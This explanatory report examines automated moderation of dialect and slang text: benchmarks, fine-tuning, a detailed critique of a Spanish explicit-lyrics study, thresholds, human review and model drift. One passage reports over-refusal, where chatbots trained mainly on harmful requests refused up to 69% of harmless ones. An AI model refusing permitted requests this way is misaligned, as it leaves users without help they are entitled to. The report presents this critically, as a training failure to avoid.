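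Even F1 is a poor guide here, because flagging every text in RabakBench would score 86.7 percent. A system could score 88.1 by missing 21 percent of the harmful texts and never flagging a harmless one, or by catching every harmful text and flagging 88 percent of the harmless ones. On the 391 cases that native speakers wrote, LionGuard 2 led its nearest competitor by smaller margins, 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay, which are probably better estimates of its advantage in those languages.

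### Training on pairs with the same meaning

Fine-tuning can also target the gap between dialects directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard American English. They asked three language models to rate each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models tended to rate the AAE tweets less favourably when given each version separately, and the gap generally grew when they were given both together.

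The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA. They used the model's original rating of the standard version of each tweet as the correct answer for both versions. If the model had rated the standard version 4 for politeness and the AAE version 2, training would push the AAE rating towards 4.

The fine-tuning was meant to equalise ratings of traits, not decisions to flag a post, and it only partly did so. When the model rated tweets separately, the average gap shrank for half of the 12 traits. The paper's introduction lists intelligence among these, but its results section says that the gap for intelligence grew. When the model saw both versions of a tweet together, the gap grew for eight traits. A prompt that asked for fair ratings sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effect was less predictable.

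A moderation team could use the same idea by training a model to give the dialect and standard English versions of a post the same probability of breaking a rule. But equal predictions can still be wrong. A model that misses a threat in standard English would learn to miss it in the dialect too, and a model that flags every post treats both versions equally. The team should train the model to match an expert's label on both versions, rather than its own earlier answer. It should also leave out pairs in which rewriting changes the meaning, as easily happens with reclaimed slurs.

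### How fine-tuning goes wrong

A fine-tuned model may learn an accidental feature of the data. In ChineseHarm-Bench, the harmful texts are real violations from a large social platform, but the harmless ones come from a collection of chatbot-style answers. A model could tell many of them apart by writing style without applying the rules. Liu and colleagues report that small models did about as well as leading models when they were given the annotators' rules and trained on texts written by a larger model. Their benchmark contains too few ordinary posts to measure how often these models would flag them.

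With lyrics, the model may learn to rely on an accidental feature such as an artist's name, a producer's tag or a favourite word. The team can check for this by removing names and tags from the test verses and seeing whether the verdicts change. Contrast cases also help, both in the test and in training. For example, if every training verse with "bed" is explicit, the training set needs some non-explicit verses that use the word, such as verses about being tired.

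Training can also reduce misses by making the model flag more of everything, including harmless text. Lim and colleagues show this effect in a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, rather than in a classifier that moderates posts. They started from SEA-Lion, a Southeast Asian version of Llama 3, and used Singlish texts from the LionGuard project. The table compares four training methods. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while KTO can also learn from single answers marked good or bad.

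| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful requests only | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same method and differ only in the second stage's data. Leaving harmless requests out of that stage made the model wrongly refuse 30 times as many of them, and barely reduced the number of harmful requests it answered. The DPO training data also contained only harmful requests, so refusing was always the better answer. A moderation model trained mostly on violations could similarly learn to flag harmless text.

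Lim and colleagues used LionGuard to judge whether the chatbot's replies were toxic, and the results revealed a possible weakness in the classifier. After SFT and KTO, the chatbot refused 99.6 percent of the harmful requests, yet LionGuard classified 8.7 percent of its replies to them as toxic. At least 8.3 percent of the replies were therefore refusals that LionGuard classified as toxic. Some refusals may have repeated offensive words, or LionGuard may have flagged them because of their topic.

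Finally, a model trained on one variety of a language may do badly on other text. On BeaverTails, a general English safety test, the first LionGuard had an F1 of 35.0 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for OpenAI's service. It did badly even on a separate set of Singlish hate-speech tests, where it scored 45.5 percent and OpenAI's service scored 89.6 percent. The first LionGuard had learned to moderate comments from particular forums rather than Singlish in general.

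LionGuard 2 scored 73.7 percent on BeaverTails and 98.8 percent on the Singlish hate-speech tests. Its training data included public English datasets and it had a different embedding model, so it isn't clear which change helped more. On RabakBench, it remained weak in Tamil, scoring 66.6 percent, behind guard models from Google and Meta. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it again on the standard variety, on other dialects and on texts from a source it didn't train on.

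### Choosing a remedy

A team can usually tell where to start from the model's errors. If the model explains a lyric correctly but applies the wrong standard, the team should rewrite the policy and add borderline examples. A policy prompt also suits a platform that changes its rules often, or one that has only a few hundred labeled examples and needs them for testing.

A glossary is the better choice if most of the errors come from a few dozen words that the model misunderstands. It takes effect immediately, and an expert can correct it without an engineer. The team should test each entry by running the affected texts with and without it, since a current general-purpose model may already know the word.

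Fine-tuning makes more sense if mistakes remain spread across many words and constructions after the team has tried instructions and glossaries. It also suits platforms with too many posts to send each one to a large model. LionGuard 2 needed about 26,000 training texts, and few communities could pay experts to label that many. It is more realistic to have language models label the training set, while experts label all of the validation and test texts and correct as many training labels as they can. The team should start with a small classifier on embeddings and move to LoRA if the embeddings can't separate the texts it needs to tell apart.

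If the errors come from missing context, the engineers may need to send the model the earlier messages before anyone pays for more labels.

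## A worked case: sexual content in reggaeton and trap lyrics

A Spanish study from February 2026, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, covers most of the steps described so far on a scale small enough to check by hand. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026) adapted a GPT model, from the family behind ChatGPT, to label songs as sexually explicit or not. The songs were reggaeton, a dance genre with Caribbean roots, and trap, a Spanish-language relative of American hip-hop.

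The work began as an undergraduate thesis by Zamacola Sanchez de Lamadrid, which lists every test song and the models' answers. Those lists undermine one of the paper's main results.

### Why word lists struggle with these songs

For each explicit training song, the researchers wrote down the phrases that made it explicit. One is "te vo'a dar hasta que Dios diga", roughly "I'm going to give it to you until God says stop". Every word in it is ordinary, so a filter that blocked "dar" (to give) would also block many harmless songs. Another is "tus poses favoritas" ("your favourite positions"), which could be about photographs in a different song.

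A third example, "te gusta que te den bellaqueo", uses Caribbean slang for sexual arousal and behaviour. Standard dictionaries don't include "bellaqueo", but this gap is much easier to fix because anyone who knows the word can add it to a list.

Many of the songs also use direct sexual language. The thesis lists phrases from 49 explicit songs, and 34 of them contain some form of *culo* (arse), *chingar* (fuck), *sexo*, *booty*, *bellaqueo* or *perreo* (a grinding dance). A list of these six words would therefore catch 69 percent of the songs, not far below the 73 to 80 percent that the adapted model caught in its tests. That figure overstates how well the list would work, because the words come from the same songs used to judge it, and it doesn't measure how many harmless songs the list would flag. Even so, it makes a word list an obvious thing to test, and the researchers didn't test one.

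### One hundred songs and one expert

One expert, probably the first author, labelled all the songs in the training set, 50 explicit and 50 non-explicit. In the thesis proposal, *Detección automática de violencia o contenido sexual explícito en canciones*, Zamácola Sánchez de Lamadrid (2024) reports having already labelled the explicit songs "como experto" ("as an expert"). If the same person also labelled the test songs, the tests measure how well the model reproduced one person's judgement. The paper acknowledges that a single annotator may have idiosyncratic biases.

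Some of the labels look idiosyncratic. The only phrase listed for "La Falda" is about smoking, with a note that it refers to drugs. The only phrase listed for "Mala Mía" is about leaving in bed what happened between two people, which hints at sex without describing it. The model therefore had to learn a category that included graphic descriptions, hints and at least one song with no sexual phrase listed.

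A later study, *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics* (Sticco, 2026), used gpt-5.1 to score 1,259 reggaeton songs from 0 to 4 on nine themes, with separate scores for suggestive and explicit sexual content. On a scale rescaled to 0 to 1, the average was 0.45 for suggestive content and 0.27 for explicit content, and the correlation between the two was only 0.47. If these scores are roughly right, a single yes-or-no label for sexual content loses a distinction that matters a great deal in this genre.

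It is also unclear how the Spanish researchers adapted their model. The paper describes fine-tuning with an added classification output, but gives no model version, learning rate or number of passes through the data. The thesis calls the tool a "customizador de GPT" and says that the training lyrics were compiled in a Word document. That sounds more like a custom version of ChatGPT, which a user sets up with instructions and uploaded files without changing the model's weights. If so, the study tested something closer to a glossary with examples than to fine-tuning.

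The first test included Bad Bunny's "DTMF", which came out in January 2025, so the researchers ran the test between then and February 2026. The models they tested are older than those in use in December 2026.

### Two tests and a correction round

The researchers first tested the model on 30 new songs, half of them explicit. They studied its five mistakes, gave it feedback and tested it again on 30 different songs. Neither the paper nor the thesis describes the feedback.

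| | First test | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit songs caught / missed | 12 / 3 | 11 / 4 |
| Non-explicit songs flagged / passed | 2 / 13 | 0 / 15 |
| Accuracy | 25/30 = 83.3% | 26/30 = 86.7% |
| Precision | 12/14 = 85.7% | 11/11 = 100% |
| Miss rate | 3/15 = 20.0% | 4/15 = 26.7% |
| False-flag rate | 2/15 = 13.3% | 0/15 = 0% |
| F1 | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The paper's percentages match these apart from rounding. The paper calls the improvement in precision "dramatic", but the whole change is two fewer false flags and one more miss. That is a net gain of one correctly classified song, measured on a different set of songs.

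Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. If two false flags fell at random among the 30 non-explicit songs in the two tests, both would land in the first test 24 percent of the time. By the Wilson interval, zero false flags in 15 songs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 percent. The paper's statement that the corrected model "eliminates the risk of unjust censorship" is therefore far too strong. The interval for the share of explicit songs the model missed after feedback runs from 11 to 52 percent.

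The second set may also have been harder. Three of the explicit songs in the first test were by Plan B, a duo whose lyrics had the highest average sexual score of the 12 artists in Sticco's study, and the model caught all three. Without them, it would have missed three explicit songs out of 12, or 25 percent, almost the same as in the second test. The feedback may have had no effect on misses. To find out, the researchers would have had to run the original model on the second set too.

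If the feedback did make the model more cautious about flagging songs, it would wrongly flag fewer songs but miss more explicit ones. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán think this is a good tradeoff for a streaming service, because a false flag can keep a song off playlists and damage an artist's reputation, while users or human reviewers can report a song that the model missed. Their argument is reasonable for warning labels shown to adults but less convincing for parental controls, which the paper also proposes, because a quarter of the explicit songs would play and children are unlikely to report them.

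### The comparison with ordinary ChatGPT

The paper's main evidence that adapting the model helped is a comparison with ordinary ChatGPT on what it describes as 50 new songs. It reports that the adapted model agreed with the expert on 59.2 percent of them and that ChatGPT disagreed with the expert on 44.9 percent. It then claims an advantage of about 14 percentage points for the adapted model.

That figure comes from subtracting a disagreement rate from an agreement rate. If ChatGPT disagreed with the expert 44.9 percent of the time, it agreed 55.1 percent of the time, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The gap between the two models would then be 4.1 points. The percentages can't come from 50 songs, where each song counts for 2 points, but they would fit 49 songs if the adapted model agreed with the expert on 29 and ChatGPT on 27.

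A bigger problem is that the thesis's table for this comparison has no labels from the expert. It lists 51 songs, each with one label from the adapted model and one from ChatGPT.

| | ChatGPT: explicit | ChatGPT: not explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model: explicit | 19 | 8 |
| Adapted model: not explicit | 14 | 10 |

The two models agreed on 29 songs and disagreed on 22. Dividing both numbers by 49 gives 59.2 and 44.9 percent, the figures in the paper. One passage of the thesis also describes the 59 percent as agreement between the two models, but a later passage describes it as agreement with the expert.

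Both figures are therefore almost certainly rates of agreement between the two models, calculated with the wrong total. This would also explain why the adapted model's score seemed to fall from 87 percent in the second test to 59 percent here, a drop the paper doesn't discuss. With the right total, the models agreed on 56.9 percent of songs. Cohen's kappa is about 0.12, so they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

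The comparison therefore can't show which model was better. If the adapted model was right about 44 of the 51 songs, close to its accuracy in the second test, ChatGPT can have been right about 36 at most. The same limit would apply to the adapted model if ChatGPT was the one that was right about 44.

The thesis does give the expert's labels for songs with the same titles as three of the 22 disputed ones. This overlap also casts doubt on the claim that all the comparison songs were new. Shakira's "Soltera" was in the first test, where the expert labelled it non-explicit, as did the adapted model but not ChatGPT. "Bubalú" and a remix of "Ella quiere beber" were in the training set as explicit songs, yet in the comparison the adapted model flagged neither title and ChatGPT flagged both. Three songs are too few to prove much, but ChatGPT matched the expert's label on two of the titles and the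 adapted model on only one.

### Earlier research on explicit lyrics

The paper also claims to show that its model beats traditional methods such as word lists, but it doesn't test any of those methods on its own set of songs. It relies instead on scores from earlier studies and on the comparison with ChatGPT, which isn't a traditional method.

One of those scores, an F1 of 61 percent, comes from a 2018 study of Korean lyrics in which Chin and colleagues used a profanity list written by people. In the same study, a set of decision trees that looked at a wider range of words reached 78 percent. A year later, Kim and Yi, also working on Korean lyrics, found that a list's score depends heavily on how the list is made. A handmade list scored 49 percent, while a list of 25 words that software had picked by comparing explicit and clean songs scored 75.6 percent. Their neural network scored 76.6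 percent.

Fell and colleagues found much the same with 179,391 English songs, of which 9.9 percent carried an explicit label from the streaming service Deezer. They divided each word's frequency in explicit songs by its frequency in clean ones and kept the 32 words with the highest ratios. Flagging any song that contained one of these words scored 77.3 percent, measured as the average of the F1 scores for explicit and clean songs. BERT, an early language model, scored 77.7 percent, and the best neural network scored 79.6 percent. For explicit songs alone, the word list had an F1 of 58.9 percent and the best network 63 percent.

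Deezer's labels cover swearing, drugs and violence as well as sexual content, so these results don't show that a word list would work as well on sexual innuendo. Fell and colleagues examined 13 songs that the list had missed and the best network had caught. Five were explicit only in context, including one with a line about giving "it" to someone in the back seat of a car. Four contained explicit words that weren't on the list, and the other four seemed to be mislabelled. A model that uses context should have a bigger advantage over a word list in a genre with more innuendo.

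About half of the 32 words were typical of rap, including "homie" and "rapper", which are hardly explicit. A third of the hip-hop songs had explicit labels, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising the genre. Deezer's *Detecting explicit content in songs* warns about the same shortcut. The Spanish study has the better design on this point because it looked for both explicit and non-explicit songs within reggaeton and trap.

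Later researchers reported higher scores. Rospocher (2021), in *Dataset for explicit lyrics detection*, released 807,707 labelled English lyrics. The classifier developed with them represented words partly by their pieces, which helps with unusual spellings. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán cite an F1 of 88 percent for this classifier and 96 percent accuracy from *A novel approach for explicit song lyrics detection* (2023). They describe their own results as slightly below these benchmarks.

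Such comparisons mean little, because accuracy and F1 both depend on the share of explicit songs, which was half in the Spanish tests. If a tenth of the songs were explicit and the adapted model kept the error rates from its first test, its F1 would fall from 82.8 to about 53 percent. With the error rates from the second test, its F1 would stay at 84.6 percent, but it would be only about 41 percent if the true false-flag rate were 20 percent. Fifteen non-explicit songs are too few to show which of these estimates is closest.

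### An age rating for music

Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán propose replacing the single Parental Advisory label with five age ratings modelled on PEGI, the European system for video games. Separate models would score each song for sex, violence, drugs and profanity, panels of experts would decide which scores lead to which rating, and people would review borderline cases. Earlier work includes *Sistema de Aprendizaje Automático para la Detección y Análisis de Contenido Sexista*, which sorted urban-music lyrics into three audience categories by how sexist they were. Current labels seem to miss some explicit songs. Of the 623 reggaeton songs in which Sticco's method found any explicit sexual content, only 167 carried Spotify's explicit flag, which relies on information from rights holders. The main objection to the proposed ratings is that they would restrict artistic freedom.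 The two researchers answer that a rating informs listeners and doesn't ban anything, and that PEGI hasn't stopped studios from making successful games for adults. But they also want services to filter playlists and recommendations by rating, so a wrong rating could lose an artist listeners. Their experiment tested only a yes-or-no decision about one kind of content, so it doesn't show that a model could assign five ratings reliably.

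### What a convincing repeat would need

The easiest next step would be for two or three people who know the genres to label the 22 disputed songs without seeing either model's answer. This would take an afternoon and would show which model did better on the existing comparison.

A proper repeat would start with a written definition that separates suggestive from explicit lyrics and puts drug references in another category. At least three people should label each song, and they should come from more than one country, because slang in San Juan differs from slang in Madrid.

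The test also needs far more songs. For it to show that a model's false-flag rate is below 2 percent, the model would have to process about 190 non-explicit songs without flagging any. These should include contrast cases that use words such as "cama" (bed) or "calentar" (to heat up) innocently. No artist should appear in both the training and test sets. Bad Bunny appeared in both here, with songs such as "Safaera" in training and four others in the first test.

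All the systems should judge the same songs, and a useful comparison would include at least these:

- a word list that software has built from the training songs
- a current general-purpose model with only the written definition
- the same model with the definition and the table of explicit phrases
- the same model after fine-tuning, before and after any correction round

Comparing the second and third would show whether the phrase table helps, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether fine-tuning adds anything to it. Sticco's published scoring instructions would be a good starting point for the second, but they need further testing, because Sticco adjusted them using about ten hand-labelled songs and checked them on only five more. Sticco also warns that a model's dialect biases could affect the scores, because the songs contain so much Caribbean slang and language mixing.

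Finally, the researchers should publish the exact model version, the instructions, the training settings and every label. The labels matter most because, without the song-by-song tables in the thesis, nobody outside the project could have found out what the 59.2 percent measured.

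## Thresholds, human review and changing slang

In most catalogues and feeds, only a small share of the material breaks a rule, so a larger share of a model's flags will be wrong than in a test where half the material does. In its first test, the Spanish model for reggaeton and trap caught 80 percent of explicit songs and wrongly flagged 2 in 15 of the others. Half the test songs were explicit, so 86 percent of its flags were right. If a service ran it on 1,000 songs, of which 100 were explicit, the same error rates would produce 80 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, so 40 percent of its flags would be right.

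- It catches 80 percent of the 100 explicit songs, which makes 80 correct flags.
- It flags 2/15 of the 900 harmless songs, which makes 120 false flags.
- Precision is 80/(80 + 120) = 40 percent.

The model's error rates are the same as before, but there are now nine harmless songs for every explicit one. If only 10 of the 1,000 songs were explicit, it would flag 8 correctly and 132 wrongly, and precision would be below 6 percent. The general formula is:

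precision = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

Here r is recall, f is the false-flag rate and h is the share of songs that are explicit. The model would need a false-flag rate of about 1 percent, instead of 13 percent, to reach 90 percent precision with the same recall and 100 explicit songs in 1,000.

Of the 800 songs that the model passes, 20 are explicit, so a child using the filtered catalogue would come across one explicit song in 40 instead of one in 10. A parent might be happy with that even though most of the blocked songs are harmless.

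### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false flags and increases misses. The table continues the example, with invented figures for every threshold except 0.5.

| Threshold | Explicit songs caught | Explicit songs missed | Harmless songs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 360 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 18 | 74% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 95% |

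The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged song. One way to choose is to weight each kind of error by how bad it is and add up the total. If a parental filter's designers think a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, 0.2 has the lowest total of the four thresholds, at 5 × 20 + 360 = 460. For an age label, they might think a miss is only five times as bad, because adults can still play the song. Then 0.5 has the lowest total, at 220. If a flag removes the artist's account, a false flag might be 20 times as bad as a miss, and 0.95 has the lowest total, at 100.

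These weights are value judgements, and people will argue about them. At a threshold of 0.2, the parental filter blocks 40 percent of harmless songs, and some parents would switch it off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes a screening test that leads to a second look, where misses may matter most, from a decision to detain someone, where a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended.

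Timing can also make a false flag worse, since a successful appeal does little for a campaign that gets its page back after the vote. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings coalition and a Florida Senate candidate all ran into restrictions on Meta's platforms in autumn 2026. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

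The team shouldn't treat a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that a song is explicit. In the table, 132 songs score between 0.5 and 0.8, but only 30 are explicit. A model trained on equal numbers of explicit and harmless songs tends to give scores that are too high for a catalogue where explicit songs are rare. It's safer to choose the threshold by counting errors on a realistic sample.

A new model also needs a new threshold, because the same score can mean different things on different models. This will soon affect many platforms because Perspective is being phased out, which Chance and Chang see as part of a broader shift towards language models.

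### A separate threshold for each variety

Suppose a model scores dialect posts at about 0.6 when they are harmless and 0.9 when they are harmful, but scores posts in the standard variety at about 0.2 and 0.5. No single threshold would separate harmful from harmless posts in both varieties, but a threshold of 0.75 for the dialect and 0.35 for the standard variety would.

*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that using a separate threshold for each group is equivalent to correcting each group's scores and then applying one threshold to everybody. Separate thresholds compensate for scores that are consistently too high or too low for one group, even though they can look like special treatment.

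They also involve trade-offs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example with two groups, in which violations are more common in group A. The precision in the last column follows from the example's other figures.

| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Miss rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
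| Precision | 73.1% | 68.5% | about 54% |

Lowering group B's threshold brings both of its error rates level with group A's. But it nearly triples group B's false-flag rate, and almost half of the group's flags are then wrong. If group B spoke a dialect, its members would be better protected from abuse but would lose many more harmless posts. Unless the model is perfect or violations are equally common in both groups, the groups can't have the same false-flag rate, miss rate and precision.

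For the same reason, a gap in false-flag rates doesn't prove that the model's scores are skewed against a group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that the group with more violations can have a higher false-flag rate even when everyone faces the same threshold. The team should compare how common violations are in each group before it changes anything.

Separate thresholds also can't help when harmful and harmless posts in a dialect get similar scores, as in the earlier AUC example. In simulations from *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a classifier was highly accurate for one group and about 60 percent accurate for the other. When the researchers pushed it towards equalizing the share of flags that were wrong in each group, that share rose in both.

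Ghimire gives an example of a bias that variety-specific thresholds would not correct. The classifier toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" at 0.90. Both sentences are in standard English, so they would get the same threshold, and a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second.

It is also hard to work out which variety a post is in, because software often has only a few words to analyse and many people switch between varieties within a conversation. As *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) explains, the statistical model used in the tweet studies described earlier has only four categories: AAE, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. It would have no suitable category for a post in Jamaican English.

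Requiring more certainty about a tweet's dialect leaves very few tweets labeled as African American English (AAE). *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* counted a tweet as AAE only if its estimated probability of being AAE was at least 80 percent. Under that rule, one collection had 9,079 tweets in standard English and only 7 in AAE, which is too few to set a reliable threshold.

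Guessing someone's dialect can also amount to guessing their race, and people may reasonably object to a platform doing this to decide whether to delete their post. An abuser could also imitate a dialect to get a more lenient threshold. A platform can avoid some of these problems by setting thresholds by forum or music genre, which users and artists choose themselves. It could still estimate dialect when auditing error rates across thousands of posts, where a wrong guess about one person does less harm.

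### Human review

If the music service automatically flagged songs scoring above 0.95, passed those below 0.5 and sent the rest to reviewers, the reviewers would receive 60 explicit and 119 harmless songs, based on the earlier table.

| | Explicit songs flagged | Harmless songs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone at 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| With reviewers who are right 90% of the time | 74 | 13 | 85% |
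| With reviewers who are right 65% of the time | 59 | 43 | 58% |

The second group of reviewers might be competent but unfamiliar with Caribbean slang. They would still remove most of the false flags, but they would also let through 21 explicit songs that the model had flagged.

The service can choose a reviewer based on a song's genre or the forum where someone posted. A poor match does limited harm if reviewers can pass a case to a colleague by choosing "I don't know this word". Reviewers also need to see the surrounding verses or messages, and they should answer before they see the model's answer, since people may simply agree with it.

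An appeal should go to a different person who knows the variety and can read the user's own explanation. The reviewer's decision, with a short reason, can then become a new training label. But appeals can't be the only source of new labels, because users rarely appeal when their own abusive posts stay up. A model trained only on successful appeals would mostly learn to flag less.

Appeal statistics can also mislead. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in each of two varieties. Speakers of the first appeal 300 times and win 150, while speakers of the second appeal 50 times and win 40. The first group seems to suffer more mistakes when measured by reversals per removal (15 percent against 4), but the second does when measured by the success rate of appeals (80 percent against 50). The second group may have given up on appeals, so the platform can find out which group suffers more mistakes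 only by having experts check a random sample of removals in both varieties.

To find misses, experts have to read posts that the model passed. A simple random sample would contain very few violations, so experts can sample more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold. For example, if the model passed 100,000 posts and 5,000 of them were near the threshold, experts could read 500 of those 5,000 and 500 of the other 95,000.

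- Near the threshold they find 40 violations, or 8 percent, which suggests 400 misses among the 5,000.
- Among the other 95,000 they find 1, or 0.2 percent, which suggests 190 misses.

The estimate is 590 misses. Pooling the samples would give a rate of 41 in 1,000 and an incorrect estimate of 4,100. The figure of 190 for the low-scoring group is very uncertain because it is based on a single post, but the team can't drop that group, since an insult in slang the model doesn't know may get a very low score.

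### How quickly does a model go out of date?

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, tested classifiers on comments from one of Germany's largest newspapers. The newspaper's moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.6 percent. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 to November 2019 and another on the same number of comments from the whole period up to June 2020. They tested both on the same separate set of later comments. The table shows F1 in percent for four of the eight months.

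| Month of test comments | Trained on older comments | Trained on the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| January 2020 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 1.0 |
| March 2020 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 11.7 |
| June 2020 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 9.9 |

The first classifier lost 18 points in seven months. The second lost 12 on the same comments, so part of the fall must have a cause other than outdated training data, such as harder comments or a different mix of acceptable and abusive ones. The six-point difference is a better measure of the effect of outdated training data. It may be an underestimate, because only about a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the later months.

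In another test, Justen and colleagues trained a classifier on each four-month block of comments and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 31 points on later blocks, and they concluded that four months can be enough for a significant decline. They also cite an Italian study by Florio and colleagues, in which a version of BERT trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 lost about 23 points over six months of later tests.

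The German figures probably exaggerate what would happen to a current language model. The pandemic began during the test, and the most common new words were pandemic terms such as "corona" and "lockdown". The classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so new words had no effect on their output, whereas a language model can often infer a new word's meaning from the rest of the sentence. The change was also largely in what people wrote about rather than in their slang.

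The evidence on general-purpose models is thinner than it first appears. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on posts from a Singaporean dataset dated 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 76 percent on the 2017 posts to 60 percent on the 2022 posts, which looks like a serious loss of ability to detect hate.

Most of that fall seems to have happened because hateful posts were rarer in the 2022 sample. One small model in the study flagged almost nothing, and its scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 29 percent of the 2022 posts. Given those shares, GPT-4o must have missed about 20 percent of hateful posts in both years. Its false-flag rate rose from about 30 to 36 percent, but the rise could be chance because the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts.

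A second experiment gives better evidence that new words affect models' verdicts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4 percent of them and GPT-3.5 on 14.9 percent. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The coinages included harmless terms such as "doomscrolling", and hostile slang could have a larger effect because the new word may be the only sign of hostility.

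### Noticing a new meaning

A new word is fairly easy to spot. Software can count the words used in each community every month and list those that have suddenly become common, and someone from the community can explain them. A new meaning for an old word is harder to notice. "Snowflake" became a political insult but still means a flake of snow, and its total count might hardly change. The words around it are a better clue, for example if "snowflake" starts to appear near "offended" more often than near "winter".

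Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for words of this kind. They collected 21,263 candidates from existing lists of abusive terms and kept those with both a harmless and a derogatory sense in Wiktionary. Each word also had to appear in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and modern online posts. A language model then assessed the definitions without seeing the word, because models tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it always was. Further filtering left 19 words with 117 senses in total.

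This procedure suits historical research better than live moderation. It can find only words already on a list of abusive terms, and a platform needs to know about a new insult months before it is listed. Reviewers who choose "I don't know this word" could give an earlier warning.

The team should record when each test text was written and add new texts regularly. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets from fields such as medicine and law. Predicting the next year's score from the latest year's alone gave errors about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all earlier years. Recent results had the same advantage with two GPT-5.6 models on two tasks. None of the tasks was moderation, but slang probably changes faster than patent classification, which was one of them.

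A small team could label 60 harmful and 60 harmless new texts each quarter. That is roughly enough to detect a rise from 10 to 30 percent in either error rate between quarters, by the formula given earlier for comparing two groups. Detecting smaller changes would take longer.

Labels also need dates, because a label of "harmless" that was right in 2015 may be wrong for the same sentence today. When a word's meaning changes, experts should recheck old training texts that contain it and remove those that would now teach the model the wrong meaning. EFF cites a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report that found inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. The report attributed them to changes in the languages and a shortage of annotators who spoke them.

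Justen and colleagues suggest retraining regularly on recent data while dropping the oldest, and having people label the texts the model finds hardest to classify. For slang moderation, people should also label some random texts, since the model may misclassify a coded term with high confidence. How often to retrain is an open question. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier for Stack Exchange questions fell from an AUC of about 0.76 to below 0.45 in a year, and quarterly retraining restored much of its accuracy. Those questions have little in common with slang, so a platform should choose its retraining schedule by testing its own model on texts from different dates.

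### The case for automation, and what outside bodies ask for

A newspaper can pay people to read every comment, but a large social network has too much content for that. Meta's users produce more than 100 billion items in a quarter. At ten seconds per item, reviewing 100 billion would take more than half a million people working full time for three months. Without affordable moderation, some publishers give up on comments. Justen and colleagues recall that the American broadcaster NPR closed its comment sections in 2016 after trolls overwhelmed them.

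Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2024 about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, two of Meta's reviewers had reached opposite verdicts on the same video. A model with fixed settings is easier to hold to one standard, though it may repeat the same misreading of a dialect across millions of posts.

EFF considers relief for human moderators the main benefit of automation. Many moderators earn little and suffer serious psychological harm from what they have to watch. But the people who label disturbing material to train the models face much the same problem, so automation shifts some of the exposure to them.

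In July 2026, York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, set out EFF's eight recommendations. Six are for companies:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them
- disclose when and how automated systems take part in decisions
- audit these systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data, marginalised communities and conflict zones
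- let users appeal and supply context, and have people decide the appeals promptly
- assess the effect of moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside vendors to the same principles

The other two recommendations are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation or dictate platforms' design choices. The recommendation on appeals could go further, because a human reviewer who doesn't know the dialect may repeat the model's mistake. Meta's plan to rely less on outside reviewers and more on AI is hard to reconcile with the first recommendation.

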